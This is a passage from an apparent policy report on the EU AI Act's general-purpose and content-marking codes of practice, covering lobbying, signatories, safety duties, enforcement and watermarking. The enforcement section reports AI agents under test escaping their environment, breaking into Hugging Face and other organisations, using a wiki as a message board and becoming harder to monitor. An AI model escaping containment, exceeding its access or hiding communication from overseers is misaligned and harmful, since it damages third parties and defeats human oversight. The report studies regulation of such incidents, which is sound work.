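The allegation of capture rests partly on unequal access to the chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, model providers attended dedicated workshops with them. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of invited organisations. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, so they could answer other speakers only with emojis.

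A participant from the rights group Article 19 recalled that civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Reporters Without Borders left in protest. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them.

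Access became more unequal towards the end of the drafting. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared completion. Experts from the working groups also told Torchio and Goodgeri that the Commission became markedly less open around the time of the third draft. Unequal access mattered more at this stage than in the earlier workshops because the chairs published no drafts between March and July, so outsiders could not see or contest changes.

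The companies could also threaten not to sign. Meta said it would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. Soon afterwards, Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Euronews (2025) reported that the American government added pressure with a letter opposing the code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the largest developers refused to sign.

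The evidence about the Commission's consultants is weaker. Three firms helped the AI Office run the process, and insiders said the firms also summarised written comments for the drafters. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award during that work. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The investigation also gives no example of a consultant slanting a summary.

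Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches officials. The study predates the code's drafts and records what experts believe, so it cannot show that anyone captured the drafting in Brussels. But it suggests examining who decides which questions count as reasonable, as well as meetings and lobby papers.

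### The replies

The workshops have a legal basis in Article 56(3), which allows the AI Office to invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and other groups "may support the process". The duties also bind only providers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Office to include civil society. The chairs could meet other groups separately, and when they published the third draft they planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

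Companies felt outnumbered. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as led by members of civil society. But the number of participants on each side is a poor measure of influence when companies have whole policy departments and a civil society group may have only one person following the entire process.

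A better defence is that developers know things nobody else does, such as how long a test takes, what access an evaluator needs and which safeguards fail. Rules written without that knowledge might be impossible to follow or easy to evade. This argument supports the changes to outside evaluation, where the shortage of qualified evaluators was a practical problem. It gives much weaker support to the changes to the other two provisions. Whether developers must assess the risk of discrimination and how much they must find out about a purchased dataset are mainly political and legal questions, on which equality bodies and authors also have expertise. Several chairs were also AI researchers who could judge some of the companies' technical claims themselves.

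Some cuts may also have brought the code back within the law. A code can explain the Act's duties but cannot add to them, and Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) argued that the draft threatened to undermine the Act by doing so. The AI Office had similar doubts about the list of systemic risks. It added a note to the second draft that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because the definition has to be the same for companies that do not sign the code. Industry lobbyists also made the overreach argument, but it is not wrong for that reason.

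Finally, companies did not get everything they wanted. Outside evaluation stayed compulsory in most cases, signatories must publish summaries of their safety documents, and the duties took effect on time although the American government had pushed for a pause. Meta still refused to sign, saying that the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Its refusal is evidence against the view that industry completely captured the drafting, though a company may refuse even a code it helped to weaken. Torchio and Goodgeri criticise the concessions but call the final code "an acceptable compromise".

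### What the drafts can prove about influence

Comparing drafts shows what changed, when, and in whose favour, but not why. The change on discrimination comes closest to proving influence, because two companies made a specific and unusual request and the next draft included what they asked for. No new evidence about discrimination seems to have prompted the change, and the argument that other laws were a better place for it had been available from the start. But the chairs might have found that argument persuasive without any lobbying, or heard it from a government or the AI Office's lawyers.

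The pattern across the three provisions adds some support to the view that industry pressure worked. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright", and companies then gained more on copyright than on evaluation. But the same result would be expected if the first copyright measures went furthest beyond the Act, which on copyright requires only a policy to comply with existing law.

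Conclusions drawn from comparing the drafts also depend on what the chairs put in the first one. If they included more than they hoped to keep, the comparison exaggerates what the public lost. If they left out ideas that they knew developers would never sign, it misses the influence companies had before the first draft appeared. The chairs are best placed to supply the causal link that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but they have signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

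## The general-purpose AI code once the duties could be enforced

Providers of new general-purpose AI models have had to meet the duties behind the code of practice since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that date, agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. The incident became the first serious test of the code and the Office's new powers.

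### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta had not signed any of the code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

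OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. In a Reuters interview excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with the industry. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright measures an overreach. Meta considered the whole code an overreach. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

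In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 full signatories to the code. By September, eight small organisations, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, were no longer on the list and one new company had joined. The Commission gave no reason for the removals. No large developer left when fines became possible, whereas platforms dropped many of their disinformation commitments shortly before audits began. This fits the expectation that companies gain little by leaving a code when the law binds them anyway, but the power to fine is too recent for a firm conclusion.

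The safety chapter has no practical effect for most signatories because they do not build models with systemic risk. The experts who wrote it assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

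### What the safety and security chapter requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' (2025) chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments that apply throughout a model's life.

A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and control systemic risks. It must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before putting the model on the European market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It must review the framework at least once a year after release, or earlier if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on the framework.

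Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always examine four (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and look for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a label such as "moderate".

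The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using the criteria in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, the first tier might cover models that can find known software flaws, the second those that can carry out a complete attack on a small firm, and the third those that can attack a power grid. The framework describes the safeguards each tier requires. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and users can get round safeguards. If the risks are unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced them.

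The chapter does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories could set different limits and both follow the code, provided each can justify its choice.

Companies must normally send the AI Office a model report by the day they release a model. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, and states the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials do not have to rely on summary scores. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends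 an interim version first.

Finally, signatories must report serious incidents. The deadline runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
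| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

While an incident is unresolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks. It files a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The signatories also agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies one less reason not to report.

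### Commitment 8: who is responsible for risk

Commitment 8 deals with a problem inside the company. The people who know a model best often run the research or product team that wants to release it. The commitment therefore divides the work into four responsibilities, and a company that allocates them as follows is presumed to comply with this part of the code:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
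|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Assess risks and monitor how the company handles them | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process works | An audit chief or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

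Suppose tests show, a week before launch, that a model is much better at cyberattacks than its developer expected. The head of product is responsible for managing the risk, even though a delay would hurt sales. The chief risk officer, who has no sales target, assesses the same results separately. The board committee can ask why the launch is going ahead, and the auditor later checks whether everyone followed the framework. However, Commitment 8 does not give the risk officer a veto. A launch has to stop only if the company itself concludes that the risk is unacceptable.

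The other two parts of Commitment 8 concern resources and culture. People responsible for risk must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, since safety tests can compete with training for the same chips. Signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who inform the authorities about systemic risks. An earlier draft had a separate commitment on whistleblower protection, which the code now lists as an example of good practice.

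In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these few pages. It finds that the division of responsibilities most needs clarification, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. The report helps fill in the code, which itself fills in the Act. Each document is easier to revise than the one above it, as supporters of the design want. But signatories had to appoint people and write their frameworks before they had the checklist.

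### Evidence of compliance

Much of the code describes things that leading developers already did or had promised to do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a University of Oxford study, compared a draft of the code with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This helps explain why large developers could sign. It also makes a published safety framework weak evidence of the code's influence, since Meta had published one before it refused to sign.

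The content of the frameworks is more informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against criteria that resemble parts of the code. A framework gets 0% for not mentioning a criterion, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for partially addressing it and 50% for covering it moderately well. The overall score is an average weighted by each criterion's importance for managing risk. All the frameworks scored poorly, with the best at about a third of the maximum.

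These scores do not show that signatories broke the code, because the researchers used criteria other than the code's own and chose the weights themselves. The scores also measure what companies write down, so a careful company with a brief framework can score lower than a careless one with a long framework. But the code requires companies to describe and justify their methods in their frameworks, so missing detail is still a weakness.

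Outside groups have also started to use the code as a benchmark. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a model framework and marked which passages it had derived from the code or the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) compares companies' arrangements for reporting incidents with the code's Commitment 9. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but a company's own account cannot replace an inspection.

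The AI Office holds the best evidence, because it receives companies' frameworks and model reports almost unredacted. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. As of early December 2026, the Office does not seem to have published an assessment of any company's compliance, and there appears to be no study comparing signatories with similar companies that refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, but outsiders cannot tell whether its alternative method of compliance is better or worse than following the code.

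### From informal contact to formal requests

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the year without fines was meant to give companies time to work out with the AI Office how to meet the requirements. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". He is a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, so he saw the supervision from the companies' side.

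The Commission's powers over these companies now go well beyond fines. It can demand documents, test models or have others test them, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering such measures, it will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can then make these binding. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information or for giving a false or incomplete answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

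The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, to more than 30 providers. According to Cornelißen, one set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. Besides its complaint tool, the Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel when they finished the code.

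It is not clear who received the requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the recipients as leading developers, whereas Cornelißen, relying on Agence Europe, writes that most were companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. Cornelißen's account would fit a cooperative approach, in which companies that already talk to the regulator get fewer formal letters. Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether Meta, which did not sign the code, received more requests than the companies that did.

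### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

If the code applied to the test, OpenAI would have had to file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, because a cyberattack on another company's live systems almost certainly counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. It would also have had to describe the harm, the victim, the chain of events and its response, and later analyse the causes. It would then have had to check whether its framework was still adequate and whether its reasons for calling the model's risks acceptable still held. The incident bears on two of the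 four compulsory risks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Accounts differ on how the Commission found out. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both may be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the blog post appeared, or if Benifei did not know about the notification. The order matters because a regulator that first hears of an attack from the news cannot yet rely on the reporting system.

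The same question arose in a second case in September, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission said that the company had filed an incident report but declined to say when. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the public confirmation. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". If this incident counted as serious, the filing date would show whether OpenAI complied.

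The Commission then increased the pressure in steps. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

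Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

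Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

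The code supports the Commission's side of the argument. Its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a code can only explain the Act's duties. If Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act, the Commission cannot fine a signatory for neglecting its promises about testing, because that would breach only the code.

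Whether the exclusion for tests before release applies may depend on which model was involved. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models took part in the break-in, including the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the European market, the exclusion would fit poorly, because the Act's duties continue after a model goes on sale. The exclusion would be easier to defend for an unreleased model. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it had planned an isolated test, but the Commission could point out that the agents did not stay isolated.

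Excluding research makes sense because developers have to test for dangerous abilities to find them, and a duty to report every failed experiment could discourage testing. The exclusion makes less sense when a test harms someone outside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face was the same whether or not anyone in Europe could buy the model. The Commission may also be able to act without settling the question, for example if a company gives misleading answers or if the incident shows that the company's report on a released model was wrong.

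### Who checks what the companies declare

Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026, and its safety unit had about 40 in a September count. If 15 companies build models with systemic risk, 36 people is fewer than three per company. The code's chairs had called for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also wanted better pay and faster hiring, and pointed to the British AI Security Institute, which had recruited experts from leading developers although it has no law to enforce. In a more recent open letter, eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Until then, AI Founders expects the Office to respond mainly to complaints rather than inspect companies systematically.

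The number of staff matters because much of the safety chapter relies on the companies' own judgement. The developer sets the tiers, runs most of the tests, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports its own incidents. Uuk reports that in November 2026 The Future Society and other organisations, joined by researchers such as Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company used and whether its test results are correct. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

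The declarations are subject to some checks. The code requires outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office can ask for more samples from any relevant test or demand access to the model. Other bodies can help too, and Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing advanced models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in September. But each check needs someone skilled enough to recognise that a test was too easy or that a reassuring result came from a badly designed experiment. Incidents are harder still to check, because an official cannot ask about an attack that nobody outside the company has noticed.

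The Commission's reply concentrates on its powers. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the Commission insists the Act is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans. In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that it could recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Commissioner Virkkunen, facing criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement, promised to keep enforcing the rules and argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. These replies do not address the complaint about staff. The regulators that Ayres and Braithwaite called "benign big guns" also had enormous powers but hardly ever used them.

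The Office nevertheless has good reasons to start with cooperation. Methods for testing these models are still developing, and the companies know far more about the models than the Office does. If the Office fined the first company to report an incident, the others would report as little as possible. Informal contact also lets officials learn what a good report should contain before they have to prove in court that a company's report is inadequate. With so few staff, the Office can fix more problems by persuasion than by litigation, provided most companies want to comply.

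Persuasion needs a credible threat behind it, and the Commission has started to escalate with OpenAI and Anthropic. Within about two months, it moved from voluntary documents to formal requests and then to further questions. That counts against the view that the largest companies have captured their supervisor. But by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any formal investigation or fine under these rules. The two companies had also themselves disclosed at least part of what happened, which made this an easier test than a developer that kept quiet about a similar incident would be.

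## The code on marking AI-generated content

The AI Act's second code of practice covers the marking and labelling of content that AI has generated or altered. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models, signed this one.

### The duties in Article 50

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as spelling checkers, are exempt.

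Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For obviously artistic or satirical works, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. For example, a town council that publishes an unchecked AI summary of a planning decision must label it, but a newspaper whose editor has checked the same summary doesn't have to.

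*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) points out that Article 50(2) does not name a marking technique or define its four quality criteria. A provider cannot tell from the Act whether a mark that survives cropping but not a photograph of the screen counts as robust. The requirement is an open norm in Kaplow's sense, and the code is supposed to supply its content.

### Two layers of marks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) has one part for providers and another for deployers, and an organisation signs whichever applies to it. The providers' part normally requires two kinds of mark. The first is metadata, information attached to a file, which the provider signs digitally so that tampering shows. The second is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the content itself that software can detect and that is hard to remove.

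Signed metadata and watermarks make up for each other's weaknesses. Signed metadata is precise but is lost in a screenshot. A watermark can survive the screenshot, but detecting it is a statistical judgement and usually requires the provider's own tool. The experts who wrote the code concluded that, for most content, no single technique yet meets all four criteria. Signatories may later switch to other techniques, or to just one, if they can prove that the replacement works at least as well.

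The code does not name a metadata technology. But according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the only one that fits the code's description is C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from. That makes the code close to a fixed rule on this point.

Plain text needs only a watermark, because it cannot carry metadata when someone copies it into an email. Signatories must watermark any text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 150 English words.

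The code also calls for tests of whether marks survive compression, cropping, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks. It sets no maximum error rate, and companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. There is a case for waiting to set a limit, because a single one might be unattainable for short texts and too easy for images. But without a limit, two signatories can both follow the code even if one's detector is much less accurate than the other's.

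### Detectors and small firms

Signatories must offer a free tool for detecting their marks and open it to the general public if the public may come across the content. They may restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, until the technology becomes more reliable. A teacher who misread a weak result from such a detector could accuse an honest pupil of cheating.

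Separate detectors are of little use to a fact-checker who doesn't know where a picture came from and would have to try them one after another. Signatories must therefore make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a common interface, build a shared detector or put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

Small firms may keep simpler records. Any signatory can use marks and detectors made by its model supplier or a specialist company, and rely on the maker's tests, but it remains responsible for the result. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of a costly detector, but never authorities, journalists or researchers. These terms make signing affordable for a start-up that builds on a large developer's model, but the start-up then depends on that developer's watermark. If its supplier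 offers none, the start-up has to find or build its own.

### Labels for the public

The part for deployers covers labels that people can see or hear. The main element of the visible label is the letters "AI", and the Commission offers a free icon. Viewers must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. A deepfake video needs the label at the start and after advertising breaks, and an audio deepfake normally begins with a spoken notice. A film can carry the notice in its credits.

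The Commission tested several icons on users in different member states. Versions with an explanatory word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice, so the final set includes one icon for generated content and one for modified content. This is a small example of the regulatory learning that supporters of flexible rules hope for.

### From the first draft to the final text

According to the European Commission, six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants and three rounds of consultation. The experts published a first draft on 17 December 2025 and a second on 5 March 2026.

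The final code relaxed the record-keeping requirements for the exemption covering text that a human has reviewed. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft required anyone relying on the exemption to keep logs identifying the reviewer and the date of approval. Under the final code, publishers need a review policy and a named person or organisation with editorial responsibility, but they need not document individual reviews. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can keep their existing procedures.

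Publishers had the most to gain from this change, but no public document seems to link it to a particular request. Technology companies had pressed for lighter rules in general. At their association's roundtable in December 2025, participants warned against overly prescriptive requirements and "labelling fatigue", according to CCIA Europe's *In Pictures* (2026). The European Commission then presented the second draft as more flexible and less burdensome, which is consistent with industry pressure. However, CADE's *European Commission publishes second draft code for labelling AI-generated content* lists academics, civil society groups, governments and members of Parliament among those whose comments the experts used.

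There is also a good argument for dropping the logs, since a newsroom would otherwise have to record every approval so that officials could inspect it. But without them, an authority will find it hard to establish whether anyone read a particular article before publication.

CADE reports that the second draft combined metadata with watermarks and made fingerprinting optional. The final code does the same. In fingerprinting, a provider stores a compact description of each output and later compares suspicious files with these descriptions. Leaving it optional saves providers money and protects users' privacy, because providers don't have to keep a database of what users have generated.

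Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) finds that the code's final text is less prescriptive than the first draft in some respects but gives more detail on technical requirements and labels.

### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, and that about half of them were small, recently founded companies. By 18 November, 266 had signed. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' part and 219 the deployers' part, so 56 had signed both.

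The providers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. The deployers are more varied and include Lufthansa, Bulgari, Greek and Lithuanian news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. The total somewhat overstates how widely the code has spread, because 14 of the entries are local offices of two agencies, McCann and Universal Media.

Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, ByteDance and xAI were not on the November list. xAI's absence stands out because images from its chatbot Grok led to the ban on nudification systems. These companies must still obey Article 50, and some may mark their output without signing. Adobe, for example, helped found the coalition behind C2PA.

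Signatories commit to every compulsory measure in their part of the code. Providers must test their marks before releasing a system and regularly afterwards, document how they comply, and give authorities access to their tools. Signing has the same limited legal effect as signing the first code. The European Commission warns that if a company does not sign, different national authorities will judge its own method case by case.

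### Fifty-three days' notice

The supporting documents arrived shortly before the duties, as Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri recount in *Watermarking* (2026):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The experts' final code appears |
| 8 and 9 July 2026 | The Commission and then the AI Board find it adequate |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes guidelines on what Article 50 covers |
| 2 August 2026 | The duties begin to apply |
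| 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems already on the market by 2 August must also mark their output |

A provider that launched a new image generator on 2 August had 53 days to adapt to the final code and 13 to study the guidelines. That is very little time to build a watermark into a model, test it and set up a public detector. Companies that had followed the drafts were better prepared, because the March draft already combined metadata with watermarks, and this favoured firms with staff in Brussels. Small firms that relied on a supplier's watermark could do little until the supplier was ready.

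Lawmakers eased the problem only for older systems, by giving them more time. The Commission's proposal would have given them until 2 February 2027, as Slaughter and May noted, but the 2026 amendment shortened this to 2 December 2026, when the nudification ban also took effect. The extra time applied only to machine-readable marking, so deployers still had to start labelling deepfakes in August. A company that released a generator in late July had four months longer to mark its output than a competitor that released one in early August, which gave companies a reason to release before the cut-off.

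The short notice also explains some of the gaps in the code, which postpones linking detectors until 2027 and leaves common benchmarks for a task force to work on later. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years.

### How well text watermarks work

Most of the recent evidence concerns text, the hardest kind of content to mark. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed the code and began watermarking the output of its chatbot, Claude, worldwide in August. The method is based on Google's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024. When the model has several suitable next words, the method uses a secret key to slightly favour some of them. A detector with the same key counts how often the favoured words appear.

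Many users objected, and some cancelled their subscriptions. They feared that the watermark would make answers worse, especially computer code. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download. In prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a different random seed did. In code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. But the detector did little better than chance on code, where the model seldom has several equally good ways to continue.

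Editing weakens the signal quickly. In a typical design the detector checks each token together with the four before it, so one replaced token spoils five checks. If an editor replaces a share *d* of the tokens at random, the share of checks that stay intact is (1 − *d*)^5. Replacing one token in ten leaves 59% of the checks intact. Delbianco and colleagues show that the length of text needed for a given level of confidence is proportional to the inverse square of that share, so this edit raises it about 2.9 times. If 200 unedited tokens were just enough for a verdict, the edited version would need to be about 570 tokens long.

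Real edits tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer checks than in this model. Even so, in a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, texts of around 200 tokens could be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing. They recommend that detectors be able to return "inconclusive" as a result. A complete paraphrase can remove the watermark, so a negative result does not prove that a human wrote the text. Claude also watermarks human writing that it has only edited, so a text that tests positive may still have been written by a person.

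These tests cover the published method, but outsiders cannot check how well the companies' own versions work. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release matching outputs with and without the watermark and to give accredited auditors access. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) adds that the AI Act does not require anyone to compare detection across languages or groups of people. The final code calls for tests on content of varying length, diversity and meaning, but its reliability measure does not mention languages.

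Since the duty began, nobody appears to have published a count of the services that carry the required marks. By early December, the duty had applied to older systems for only a few days.

### Why so many organisations signed

The deployers' part adds little to what the law already requires. A company that has to label its deepfakes anyway gets a free icon and instructions on where to put it. The fact that 163 organisations signed only this part is therefore weak evidence of support for the code as a whole. The AI Pact also attracted more than 230 signatories with pledges that required almost nothing of them.

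The providers' part is more demanding, and the binding duty probably mattered most here. OpenAI had built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it, partly because even a low error rate would wrongly flag many people and because it would burden non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to write. By signing the code, OpenAI committed to watermarking all but short texts. Anthropic applied its watermark to models released after 2 August, when the law began to cover new systems, and kept it despite the protests. Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to act then.

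Providers may also have signed partly because they agreed with the code's content, as Meta's signature suggests. Meta signed this code but refused the first, and both explain binding duties, so legal pressure alone does not account for the difference. The marking code contains no copyright measures and does not require outside evaluators, two of the most disputed subjects in the first code. It also lets each provider choose its own watermark and, for now, decide how often its detector may be wrong.

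## Sandboxes in finance and data protection

The AI Act's sandboxes adapt an idea from financial regulation. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, credits the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in finance in June 2016, when the UK was still in the EU. Data protection authorities in Norway and France later set up sandboxes for projects that use personal data.

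### Testing financial products on real customers

A British company normally needs the FCA's authorisation before selling a financial service, so a start-up has to meet demanding requirements before it knows whether anyone wants its product. The sandbox lets it try the product on a limited number of customers first. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five conditions for entry. The firm must work in or support British financial services, offer a genuine innovation, show a benefit to consumers, need the sandbox and be ready to test.

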